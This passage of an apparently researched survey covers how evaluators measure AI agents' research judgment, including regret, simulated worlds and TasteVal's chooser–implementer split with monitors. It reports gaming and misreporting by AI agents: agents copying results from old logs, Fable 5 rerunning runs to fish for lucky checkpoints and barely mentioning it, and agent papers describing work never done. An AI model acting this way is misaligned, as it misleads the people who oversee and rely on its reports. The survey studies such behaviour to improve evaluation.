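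The offline test used 1,000 pairs of programs that agents had derived from the same parent. The correct answer was the program with the higher best test score, counting any later versions built on it. The test excluded near-ties, and guessing would give 50%. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 65% and 67%, and having Opus 4.8 weigh the arguments of all three raised accuracy to 69%. Letting GPT-5 run small trial experiments before choosing improved accuracy much more, to 79% with five minutes of trials and 84% with four hours.

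These answers do not depend on anyone's opinion, but they favor candidates that start well. AIRA-dojo always builds on the program with the highest score, so those candidates get more follow-up attempts that could produce a high score later. A direction that starts slowly may count as wrong because the agent never developed it. The candidates also come with finished code, so a model can sometimes choose correctly by spotting a bug.

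Foster and colleagues therefore base their main claims on live runs. An agent using Qwen3.6-27B wrote 15 candidates at each step, and the same model chose among them in a knockout tournament of pairwise comparisons. Scores were scaled so that 1 matches the best published result. Over 20 tasks, with ten 24-hour runs on each, the average score was 0.684 when the agent picked a candidate at random, 0.711 when the model chose by reading the candidates, and 0.729 when it could also run trials. The average would have been 0.748 if the agent had run every candidate, without counting the time, and kept the one with the best validation score. Reading alone closed about 42% of the gap between random choice and that score, and reading plus trials closed about 70%.

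The gains are modest. A randomly chosen run with either method beat a randomly chosen run without it about 59% of the time, and the confidence intervals only just exclude 50%. Both methods, however, reached the unaided agent's final score after about 15 hours. Runs where the model chose better candidates tended to finish with higher scores (a correlation of 0.55), which is some evidence that skill at these comparisons carries over to a whole run.

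### What a choice between two options leaves out

In the version of the invented run where the agent's reasoning at hour 16 never mentions the training data, the agent failed to think of the better option. A forced-choice item that lists the data as option B supplies that idea, so a model could answer correctly every time and still spend its own run adjusting the schedule. A model given the item also knows that a decision is due, whereas an agent in the middle of a run has to notice this itself.

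The model also doesn't have to carry out the direction it chooses. With 24 GPU-hours left, a sixteen-hour option would use two-thirds of an agent's remaining compute and a four-hour option one-sixth, but a model that only states its choice uses none of it. Running trials before choosing takes time as well. Foster and colleagues got their best offline accuracy from four-hour trials, but in the live runs they allowed only about five minutes per decision, because the trials counted against the agent's 24 hours. Even so, the agent that ran trials fell behind early on and overtook the others only later.

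Finally, a forced-choice item doesn't test the decisions an agent makes after choosing a direction. An agent that picks the cleaner dataset still has to build the filter, read the result and decide whether to continue. A model that would give up on the data after one buggy filter gets the same mark as one that would find the bug, if both choose the same direction.

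## Building test problems whose best direction is known

An evaluator has to let an agent work through a whole problem to find out whether it would think of a good direction itself and drop a worse one in time. The evaluator must also know how good each direction was, which is rarely possible for an ordinary research problem. One solution is to build an artificial world with hidden rules and some directions that lead nowhere. Another is to withhold a real discovery that the agent has never seen and ask the agent to match it.

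### Regret

Regret is the best achievable value minus the value the agent obtained. Suppose an evaluator builds a training problem with three directions. The agent has 24 GPU-hours, enough for six four-hour experiments, and gains from different directions add up. The total reduction in validation loss depends on how many experiments the agent spends on each direction:

| Experiments spent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
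|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate schedule | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Training data | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Architecture | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The schedule is the trap because it gives the best first result, but further experiments on it add almost nothing. The best plan spends five experiments on the data and one on the schedule, for a total of 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22. Here is how five other strategies compare.

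| What the agent does | Value | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Spends all six experiments on the schedule | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Tries each direction once, then spends three more on the best first result (the schedule) | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Spends two experiments on each direction | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Spends three on the schedule, then three on the data | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Tries each direction once, then spends three more on the data | 0.20 | 0.02 |

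The last agent needs a reason to return to the data, which had the worst first result. The evaluator can supply one in the output of the first data experiment, such as a list of the documents the model predicts worst, most of them spam that the filter missed. Even this agent has some regret, because it had to run experiments to learn what the evaluator already knew. A sensible target is therefore the regret, usually above zero, of an excellent investigator who starts with no more information than the agent.

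An evaluator can also compute regret on real experiments if somebody has already run every option. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, used records of 2,653 AI experiments that took about 172,000 GPU-hours in total. A model predicted the gains from 16 proposed changes to a system, and the evaluators selected the three with the highest predictions. Regret was the gain lost by missing the best of the 16. On five pretraining setups, giving the model records from the other setups cut its average regret by 52%. The gains were measured in real experiments, but each experiment took about 65 GPU-hours, and the model can only choose from the list. In a simulated world, experiments take almost no compute, so the agent can try anything the rules allow.

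### Designing the world

The evaluator first decides what is true in the test problem. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) built synthetic organisms for *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, each with 20 invented genes, three external signals and three observable traits. Each diseased organism had one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The agent could raise, lower or block genes, and had to name the fault and choose an intervention to restore the healthy traits. Gogleva and colleagues knew the whole network, so they could simulate every experiment under every possible fault, including experiments the agent never ran.

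The dead end then has to look promising. In these organisms, changing a gene downstream of the fault can restore the healthy traits, which makes that gene look like the cause. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but named the true fault in only 55% of them. In *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), agents had to work out the equations of a simulated system, and the decoys were sensors that recorded only noise or a copy of another signal. The instructions warned that some sensors might be uninformative, yet the agents tried to predict at least one decoy in 115 of their 127 final models of such systems.

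The evaluator also has to check that the agent can find evidence against the dead end. Gogleva and colleagues looked for experiments whose results would differ between the true fault and a rival explanation. In 7 of 60 organisms, there was at least one rival that no available experiment could rule out, so even a perfect investigator could not have been sure of the answer. Where experiments could rule out a rival, agents ran at least one that did so in 91% of sessions. They reached the right diagnosis in only 30% of those sessions, although they typically ran 16 more experiments after first seeing the evidence.

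Because the right answer was known, Gogleva and colleagues could look for the step where the reasoning failed. They gave seven models the same experimental records, along with the two competing explanations and the result each predicted for every experiment. The models chose correctly 88–100% of the time. When they had to work out the predictions themselves, accuracy fell to 51–74%. So the models could recognise the decisive result but often could not work out what each explanation predicted.

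Experiments also need to draw on a limited budget, since an agent that can try everything doesn't have to choose. To set the budget in Unsatz, Ji and colleagues used a procedure that is given the true equations. It looks for the set of experiments that uses the least budget while still allowing the equations' coefficients to be estimated reliably. The agent receives 2.5 to 4 times that amount, which leaves room for a wrong first guess. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of 80 systems, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and seven other models solved between 17 and 24. In 55% of the failed attempts, the agent had collected enough data to fit the true equations if it had known their form. Unsatz therefore tests how well agents interpret results more than how well they choose experiments.

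#### Checking for shortcuts

A strategy without any judgment may still do well. In the problem with three directions, splitting the experiments evenly gets half of the best value. If the evaluator counts a run as successful only when its regret is at most 0.05, the even split and the other poor strategies in the table all fail.

*Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) uses this check as an admission rule for 178 difficulty levels in 27 types of problem. Scripted strategies play 64 trial versions of each level. For the level to be admitted, an oracle strategy, which tracks all the hypotheses that fit the evidence and runs the experiment that best separates them, must succeed on at least 75% of the versions. The strongest strategy that skips the deduction may succeed on at most 25%, and each known shortcut on at most 35%.

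Lorup also ran every allowed experiment in a fixed order and let the oracle interpret the results. This solved 98–100% of the trial problems about distinguishing mechanisms, but only 2–28% of those about discovering a hidden rule. The choice of experiments therefore matters for discovering a hidden rule but hardly at all for distinguishing mechanisms, so this baseline is a useful check for anyone measuring research judgment.

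A level that passes these checks can still measure something other than research judgment. On 84 of the harder problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 32 with its default reasoning effort and a limit of 16,384 tokens per call. It solved 57 at maximum effort with a much higher limit, while the oracle solved 79. Much of the model's apparent weakness came from the limit on how long it could think.

### ARIA's hidden worlds

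Evaluators have been building simulated worlds to test discovery agents for several years. DiscoveryWorld (2024) took agents through full cycles of discovery on eight topics, with up to 1,000 actions per attempt. In BoxingGym (2025), agents chose up to ten experiments on each of ten scientific models from the literature. It scored the experiments by how much information they were expected to yield, and the agent's explanation by whether it helped a second agent make predictions. NewtonBench (2026) altered familiar physical laws so that a model could not simply recall them. According to Lorup, none of these benchmarks required shortcut strategies to fail on a level before including it.

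The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, built a benchmark that also uses unfamiliar laws. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. Each has about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth. The agent, called Albert, has three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours. One copy of the model proposes hypotheses, another chooses which to test, and a third runs the experiment, so the log helps show whether a failure came from poor ideas, a poor choice among them or poor execution.

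Albert ran three times in each world with each model. Language models graded its final theories by counting the rules it had found, and people checked many of the grades. GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal rules. Gemini 3.5 Flash found two chemistry rules and all the causal ones. Neither found more than three of the five rules in any of ecology, physics or genetics, so GPT-5.5 found at most about 18 of roughly 25 rules overall. Newer models have since overtaken both.

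These scores are generous in two ways. First, Rowstron and Chadha kept only the best of the three runs in each world, so a model that finds every rule in a third of its runs would get a perfect score about 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³). Second, they did not penalise wrong rules, so a model that found three rules and invented two would tie with one that found three and invented none. This is a serious gap in a test of judgment, because judgment includes knowing what the evidence does not support.

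A second ARIA task has a known maximum quality of 100, so an evaluator can calculate regret directly. The agent mixes 40 ingredients to make the best possible material. The measurements are noisy, and each experiment after the first 15 lowers the score. When the agents could write code, Gemini 3.1 achieved the best average quality but used about 159 experiments per run, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Rowstron and Chadha concluded that the models differed partly in whether their search strategy suited the budget.

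Some early agents also searched shared folders for old logs and tried to use those results instead of running their own experiments. Rowstron and Chadha then isolated each run. Reading old logs is reasonable for a researcher, but it would have made a model look good at discovery when it had only looked up the answer.

### Whether planted dead ends resemble real ones

A planted dead end may be easier to recognise than a real one because somebody designed it to be recognisable. In one task from *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), an agent is given five failed rounds of tuning, with loss curves that have stopped improving, and has to realise that it should change course. The evidence is already collected and all supports the same conclusion. In real projects, a dead end can look like useful work. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) warns its agents against tasks that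 take effort without leading to discoveries, such as building ever more diagnostic tools or making small changes to the best existing method.

*Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a particle-physics task in which the evaluators planted a false claim about electrons. The agent tested the claim and rejected it. It then chose its own way of identifying particles and defended it with three statements that its own tables contradicted. This is a single run out of 20, but it suggests that an agent can be much more sceptical of a claim it was given than of its own.

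Kirgis and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their two runs. Neither agent started over, even though its own automated reviews kept coming back negative. Both could have handed the problem to a fresh copy of the model that had not seen the failed attempts, but they rarely did. The task required a finished paper, which may have encouraged them to continue. An evaluator who plants a dead end should therefore let the agent report that it found nothing.

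Evaluators can also use directions that failed in real life. Graveyard Bench, part of *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), draws on clinical trials that found no effect, medical practices that later evidence overturned, and retracted results. A model receives a research goal and proposes ten hypotheses. It fails if it proposes the refuted one without marking it as refuted. But one sample task names the direction (lockable storage for pesticides, to prevent self-poisoning) and asks whether the evidence has already refuted it, which is easier than avoiding the direction unprompted. A model can also pass by knowing the literature, without having to notice that its own experiments are failing.

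#### Puzzles and research

Another objection is that artificial worlds reward skill at puzzles. Lorup accepts part of this and treats the central worlds, some of which are classic logic puzzles, as tests of experimental reasoning rather than knowledge of a science. One of Lorup's training experiments gives the objection some support. Training a small model on simulated laboratory problems raised its success on new problems of the same type from 22% to 72%, above DeepSeek V4.1 Flash under the same token limits. On a broader test of laboratory data analysis, Flash scored 85% and the trained model 61%. Flash had a larger token allowance on that test, which may explain part of the reversal.

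Artificial worlds also remove knowledge of what has worked before, which good researchers rely on. Wang and colleagues asked 13 models to rank proposed changes to a small language model's training. The correlation between the models' rankings and the real results ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without past experiments to read, and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without. For one model, raising reasoning effort from low to maximum improved the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65. A world with invented laws mostly tests reasoning, so a model that does well there could still choose poorly in a field where experience matters more.

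In *SciGame*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) offer a partial solution. They turn each published law into two simulated worlds, one with the real law and one with an altered version, and give the agent the same task in both. Comparing the two scores shows how much the agent benefits from what it already knows.

### Holding back a real discovery

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested agents on a real discovery in October 2026. In its InnovationEval, an agent has to invent a technique for improving a language model after its initial training, and its score depends on how much the technique improves on a strong existing baseline. Epoch compared the result with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which the first two models tested had never seen. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model a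 single score for each attempt, while SDPO also uses written feedback, such as error messages, that explains why an attempt failed.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gains, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores after similar training times and excluded improvements from rerunning near-identical experiments. Sol seems to have adapted existing methods rather than found a new one. Fable 5's technique produced no real improvement.

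Both agents repeated near-identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its final write-up mentioned them only in passing. An evaluator relying only on the agents' reports would have credited them with progress they had not made, so someone still has to read the logs even when the test is built on a held-back discovery.

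#### The methods of five published papers

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) withholds the methods of five award-winning or highlighted papers from 2025, chosen from 1,387 for their objective scoring, public code and modest computing needs. For each paper, the agent receives the data, the scoring program and the earlier methods that the paper improved on. Garikaparthi and colleagues removed all hints of the new method from the code and blocked 160 related web addresses. They also put the method back in to check that it still produced roughly the published result.

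An agent running on GPT-5 had three attempts at each task, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. It beat the best earlier method in only 1 of 15 attempts. That attempt, on explaining predictions about time series, scored 0.589 on one measure, compared with 0.463 for the published method. On the task's other measure, the agent's best score was 0.525, below the published method's 0.602. Averaging the relative changes on the two measures gives an improvement of about 7%. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

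The agents also explored a narrow range of ideas. One task was to teach a model new categories without making it forget old ones. In more than 20 runs, every agent combined small trainable additions to the model with a penalty for changing weights that mattered for the old categories. Garikaparthi and colleagues think the code for the existing methods, which the agents could read, often steered them towards one approach.

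#### One good direction among several

InnovationEval and ResearchGym score performance rather than similarity to the paper, so an agent can reach or exceed the published result by any route.

The published result is still a poor substitute for the best achievable value. If a better method exists, the gap between the agent's result and the paper's understates the agent's regret. The comparison can also be too harsh, because an agent could make a good bet that fails, and the original researchers presumably had much more than 12 hours. To judge whether an agent did badly, an evaluator would need to know how skilled people do under the same limits.

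A held-back paper also loses its value once models have trained on it. Before Epoch finished its report, it tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and both showed signs of familiarity with SDPO. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) avoids this problem by using follow-up ideas that scientists at US national laboratories have not published. Nine agents wrote 135 papers. None met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or reported numbers that contradicted its records. However, the benchmark gives each agent a direction to pursue, so it does not test whether the agent would have chosen that direction.

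Knowing the right direction did not guarantee success in the other two tests either. In ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the agent a short description of each paper's central idea. On a task about learning new categories, the agent reached 78.5% accuracy with the hint, compared with 80.4% for its best attempt without it and 86.8% for the best earlier method. On a reinforcement-learning task, the agent understood the hint, but its program never generated the artificial training data the method depends on, and the agent scored 71, against 4,101 for the published method. The hint may have helped on a task about materials science text, where the agent reached 83% of the published score, up from 49% for its best unaided attempt.

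In InnovationEval, Astra got the highest score with a partial version of SDPO but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 also started implementing SDPO, then dropped it after several negative experiments. We cannot tell from its final score whether it gave up on a good direction too soon or had a bug that made the direction look bad.

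## Separating the choice of experiments from the skill of running them

Claude Fable 5.1's abandoned attempt at SDPO is hard to interpret because one agent chose the experiments, wrote the code and read the results. An end-to-end score, a single score for the whole run, depends on all three.

The more often an agent fails at coding, the less its end-to-end score reflects its judgment. *EXP-Bench* (2025), an early test of whether agents can carry out AI research experiments, reported failure rates of 16.1% for misclassifying the variables in the experimental design, 39.7% for leaving out essential parts of the implementation, and 29.4% for misconfiguring the software environment. A low score on that test was therefore more likely to reflect poor engineering than poor design. Agents now code much better, so the same kind of score probably reflects judgment more than it did in 2025, but the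 score alone doesn't show how much more.

Yilin Huang argued for measuring the two skills separately in a 2026 position paper, *Why AI R&D Benchmarks Need to Measure Research Judgment Separately*, which Jaffe and Sherburn cite in their introduction to TasteVal. The distinction affects how a developer can fix a failing agent. Adding a second agent to check the code can help if the failures come from bugs, but not if the agent keeps choosing the wrong experiments.

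An evaluator separates the two skills by splitting the work between a chooser, which decides which experiments to run, and an implementer, which runs them. The evaluator can then pair several choosers with several implementers, or give every chooser the same implementer.

### Crossing choosers with implementers

Suppose an evaluator pairs each of two choosers, models A and B, with each of two implementers, coding agents X and Y, and runs all four pairings on the same task. The scores below are invented, on a scale where 0 is a naive baseline and 100 is the best expert result.

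| | Coder X | Coder Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooser A | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| Chooser B | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Average | 75 | 45 | 60 |

The effect of the chooser is 20 points, which is A's lead over B averaged over the two coders. The effect of the implementer is 30 points, which is X's lead over Y averaged over the two choosers. The interaction is how much the chooser's effect depends on the implementer. A leads B by 30 points with Coder X but only 10 with Coder Y, so the interaction is 20 points. This could happen if A proposes ambitious experiments that Y's bugs often ruin, while B proposes simple ones that Y can implement correctly.

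Now suppose each model had written its own code, and A codes as badly as Y while B codes as well as X. A would score 50 and B 60, so an end-to-end test would rank B first, even though A's choices score higher with either coder.

The interaction can also be large enough to reverse the ranking of the choosers. If A scored 35 with Coder Y instead of 50, it would lose to B by 5 points with Y and still win by 30 with X. A would then lead by 12.5 points on average, even though neither model would be the better chooser with both coders.

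There is evidence of such interactions outside research. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) compared real planning guidance with a sham version on retail tasks. Two models, Qwen and Kimi, had similar baselines but responded differently to the guidance. Qwen succeeded about 17 percentage points more often with its own plan than with the sham (95% interval 7 to 27). The other three models did somewhat worse with their own plans than with the fixed guidance, although those differences may be due to chance.

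The main drawback of a grid is the number of runs it needs. Ten choosers and three implementers make 30 pairings, each of which needs several runs. If every pairing has the same number of equally noisy runs, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the chooser's effect, so measuring the interaction as precisely takes four times as many runs.

### Using one implementer for every chooser

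An evaluator who cannot run the full grid can keep the executing model fixed and vary only the plans it receives. *DCAS* (2026) does this for software repair. One model tries to fix a reported problem without a plan, with a plan of at most eight steps that it wrote itself, or with a plan from a stronger model such as Claude Opus 4.5. The scaffold, the benchmark and the model that writes the code stay the same, so any difference in results between the two kinds of plan comes from the plans.

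A single column of the grid cannot show whether another implementer would change the ranking. In the invented grid, A leads by 10 points with Coder Y and by 30 with Coder X. If an evaluator uses only one implementer, a capable one is usually the better choice, because a poor one can spoil good and bad ideas alike, leaving little difference to measure.

A good researcher also changes the plan as results arrive, so the chooser and the implementer have to pass experiments and results back and forth many times.

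#### Describing an experiment completely

The separation fails if the chooser's description leaves research decisions to the implementer. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) calls a plan that avoids this "decision-complete". Its planner has to list the exact tool and arguments for every step, and what to do if the step succeeds or fails. *FARS* (2026), an automated research system, turns each accepted proposal into a machine-readable "experiment contract", which divides a study into items, each with an ordered list of instructions. The contract is meant to improve reliability, because models often rush through a long study in one pass or declare it finished too early. An evaluator could also use it to check whether the implementer did what the chooser asked.

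A description of the experiment can be too detailed for a test of judgment, though. If the chooser has to specify every tool call, it does much of the implementation, and its knowledge of the tools affects the score again. In TasteVal, the chooser specifies what to run and why, and the implementer decides how to write the code.

TasteVal's sample task shows which decisions belong to the chooser and which to the implementer. The chooser has to select 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, and each language counts equally in the score. In Jaffe and Sherburn's example, the first experiment gives each language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens. The Zulu pool has only about 12 million, so the description specifies repeating it until the share is full, which takes more than four passes. Without that instruction, the implementer would have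 to choose between repeating Zulu and using more text from another language, which is a research decision because it could change the score. The description also fixes the order of the documents and the figures to report, but the implementer decides how to structure the code.

### How TasteVal works

TasteVal has eight open-ended AI research tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep private so that models cannot train on them. The Researcher, which chooses the experiments, has 40 hours on one H100 (an Nvidia data-centre GPU) and 120 hours of wall-clock time. The GPU clock stops while the GPU is idle, so the Researcher can think or read papers between experiments without using up its GPU hours.

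The Researcher can read the task files, look at the training and validation data, and search the web, but it cannot write or run experiment code. It submits one experiment at a time and can follow the training curves or cancel the experiment while it runs. Afterwards it sees a written report and a validation score. The final result depends on a test score that it never sees.

The implementer, called the Coder, is always Claude Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. It is not told whether a person or a model wrote the experiment description. If the description lacks an important detail, the Coder marks the experiment as failed and reports what is missing. It may redo an experiment it ran incorrectly but may not add variants of its own. Its report gives the results without explaining them or suggesting what to do next.

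Two monitors, also running on Opus 4.8, enforce this division of labour. The experiment monitor reads each description before the Coder does and rejects it if it dictates code, leaves research decisions to the Coder or would reveal test data. Its decisions matched Jaffe and Sherburn's labels on all 30 descriptions they used to check it. The report monitor reads the text of the Coder's report and sends it back if it contains test scores, interpretations or suggestions. The Researcher can also send factual questions about the Coder's progress, such as whether a slow job is stuck, to a separate model called the Liaison.

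The 24 human experts, at least two per task, directed the same Coder with the same budgets. The expert baseline is the best human attempt at each task, a higher standard than typical expert performance. The experts seem to have needed practice with the format. The experiment monitor rejected 5.6 descriptions per human run, compared with 0.5 per run for Claude Opus 5.5, and three-quarters of the human rejections were for missing detail. Rejections per proposed experiment were 69% lower in the last ten GPU-hours than in the first ten. A rejected description uses no GPU time, so Jaffe and Sherburn do not treat the rejections as clear evidence that the format held the experts back.

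### The compute multiplier

TasteVal measures judgment by how efficiently a researcher uses compute. The compute multiplier is the compute the expert baseline needs to reach a score, divided by the compute the model needs to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 GPU-hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2.

The comparison uses the best score that both the model and the expert reached. If a weak model finishes its 40 GPU-hours with a score that the expert reached after 10, its multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. OpenAI's o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, so the expert baseline needed about 3 of the 40 GPU-hours to match o1's final score.

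A strong model may beat the expert's best score well before its compute runs out. If it does so at hour 20, its multiplier is 2 no matter how much it improves afterward. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore also report a performance multiplier, which rescales the final test score so that the naive baseline is 0 and the expert baseline is 1.

Comparing every model directly with the experts would also blur the differences between very weak models, because once a model scores below the expert's first submission, an even lower score doesn't change the expert's side of the calculation. Jaffe and Sherburn instead compare each model with the closest in time of three references (GPT-4, the experts and Claude Opus 5.0) and convert the result to the expert scale. For example, if a model is twice as efficient as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 is 1.2 times as efficient as the experts, the model's multiplier is 2 × 1.2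 = 2.4. They estimate the ratio between neighbouring references from models that can be measured against both, and assume it is the same at every score.

### Results and costs

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, including the following. The brackets contain 95% intervals.

| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
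| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Expert baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 (0.71–1.15) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |

Opus 5.5 is the only model here whose compute multiplier is clearly above 1. It reached expert-level results with less than half the compute, but its final improvement over the naive baseline was only 14% larger than the experts'. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between them. The order of the top models is therefore uncertain. The upward trend is much clearer, with the multiplier doubling about every three months since December 2025.

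A model's multiplier also depends on how much it thinks. Opus 5.0 scored 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. In another test, Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had generated at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. On six of the tasks, this made it 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version at maximum effort, but total cost was 53% higher. The interval for the efficiency gain (0.86 to 2.18) is wide enough to include no improvement. Comparing one model at maximum effort with another at medium effort therefore partly compares their thinking budgets.

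An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, and an expert run cost $9,123. Both figures include the Coder, the other supporting models and GPU time at $2.50 an hour, and the expert figure also includes pay at $119 an hour. At these averages, the 24 expert runs cost about $219,000, while six runs of Opus 5.5 on each of the eight tasks cost about $13,500. An evaluator pays for the expert runs only once, as long as the tasks stay private.

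The 40 GPU-hours cost only $100, so nearly all of the gap comes from the experts' pay. Halving the compute on a TasteVal task therefore saves only about $50. The compute multiplier matters more at a frontier lab, where a single experiment may use thousands of GPUs and researchers have to compete for them.

### Giving both jobs to one agent

Splitting the work could itself lower a model's score. To test this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs, writing and running its own code with the same budgets, in six attempts at each of the eight tasks. The combined agent's compute multiplier was 0.80 (95% interval 0.38 to 1.80), compared with 0.84 when Opus 4.8 was only the Researcher. The ratio of the split score to the combined score was 1.05, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.67, so the split could still have reduced Opus 4.8's efficiency by nearly a third or raised it by two-thirds.

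The two setups reached similar scores in different ways. The combined agent did about three times as many training runs but scored its work about half as often, and it was slightly more likely to chase random variation in the validation score. It also cost about half as much in model use ($101 per run against $190) because it didn't need the monitors or the Liaison.

The comparison is imperfect because the combined agent worked at maximum reasoning effort while the fixed Coder worked at high effort. More importantly, Opus 4.8 was the implementer in both versions, so the check estimates the performance lost by separating the jobs but doesn't show how the ranking of models would change with a different Coder. Testing that would require running the same models with a second Coder.

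### Withholding the scoring rule

TasteVal gives the Researcher a reliable validation score after each submission, which real research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn made harder versions of four tasks by removing the validation set and the scoring function. The Researcher knew there was a hidden score but not how the evaluators calculated it.

This roughly halved the compute multiplier, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Claude Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The harder versions also compare models without the scoring rule to experts who had it, so the models might look better against experts working under the same conditions.

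Both models nearly always built their own evaluation sets. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled what it thought the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its own training data, and scores on that data often predicted the test score poorly. Deciding how to measure progress is part of research judgment, but the standard version of TasteVal makes that decision for the model.

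### What the split can distort

Researchers often learn from reading the code, which TasteVal's Researcher can't do. If a bug makes a spam filter remove good documents, the Researcher may see only a higher loss. A careful Researcher can guard against this by asking for a sample of the removed documents in the report. The test therefore rewards asking for the right evidence but can't reward spotting the bug in the code.

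This restriction may affect people more than models. All 24 experts asked the Liaison questions during their runs, with a median of 28, while 31% of the model runs asked none and the rest asked a median of four. The experts may have been trying to recover information that they would normally get by looking at the code. If so, the expert baseline is too low and the models' multipliers are too high. Jaffe and Sherburn tested the combined role only with Opus 4.8, so their check cannot rule this out.

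The Coder may also contribute its own judgment. The rules stop it from filling significant gaps, but any description leaves small choices open, and the Coder, Opus 4.8, is nearly as efficient as the expert baseline when it acts as Researcher. This help would benefit weak Researchers most and make the models' scores more similar. It can't be very large, however, because GPT-4 had the same Coder and scored only 0.03.

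A fixed Coder could also favour Researchers whose style suits it. The Coder, both monitors and the Liaison are versions of Claude, and so are three of the four models that scored above 1 in the standard setup. The experiment monitor showed little sign of favouritism, rejecting 0.60 descriptions per run from GPT-6 Astra and 0.52 from Opus 5.5. But the Coder might still implement some descriptions better than others, which rejection counts don't measure.

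The split also leaves out some of the most important research decisions. The evaluators choose the problem, and the Researcher has to use its whole GPU budget, so it can abandon an approach but not the project. The tasks are also easy to score and fit on a single GPU. As Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge, if models are improving more slowly at choosing problems than at running experiments, the rise in the compute multiplier overstates how fast their overall research taste is improving.

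## Having experts review the logs

Experts in the field can read the log of a run and judge each choice the agent made. This leaves the run as it is, whereas splitting the work between a chooser and an implementer changes how the agent does research and produces only a score. Experts can also recognise a good choice that led to a poor result and explain why a bad choice was bad. But reading logs takes a long time, and experts who read the same log often disagree.

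### Choosing runs and decisions

A random sample of runs shows how often each kind of mistake occurs, though it may include few examples of a rare one. A stratified sample takes a set number of runs from each group, such as each model or each outcome. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a stratified sample of 50 logs from 800 attempts at research tasks, covering all eight combinations of model and scaffold tested. An evaluator who samples extra failed runs has to weight the results to estimate how often each mistake occurs across all runs.

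The sample should include some successful runs, because raters who know that every run failed will look for a fatal mistake in each one. The sample in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) had 30 failed runs and 10 successful ones. Limiting how many decisions come from one run also helps, since a single bad assumption can spoil several of them. One sample in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage data analysis, had at most one decision per run and seven per agent.

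The evaluator then cuts each log into decision points and gives every rater the same list. Letting raters find the decisions themselves takes less preparation but makes their scores hard to compare. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026), three annotators read the log of an agent fixing a software bug and marked which of its 56 actions were points where somebody should have told the agent to pause, reflect or clarify. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was marked by all three. In *DMAIC-Bench*, three experts judged whether the work should go ahead at each of the same 30 checkpoints, and all three agreed at 26 of them. The tasks were very different, so the fixed list probably explains only part of the difference in agreement.

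### Writing the rubric

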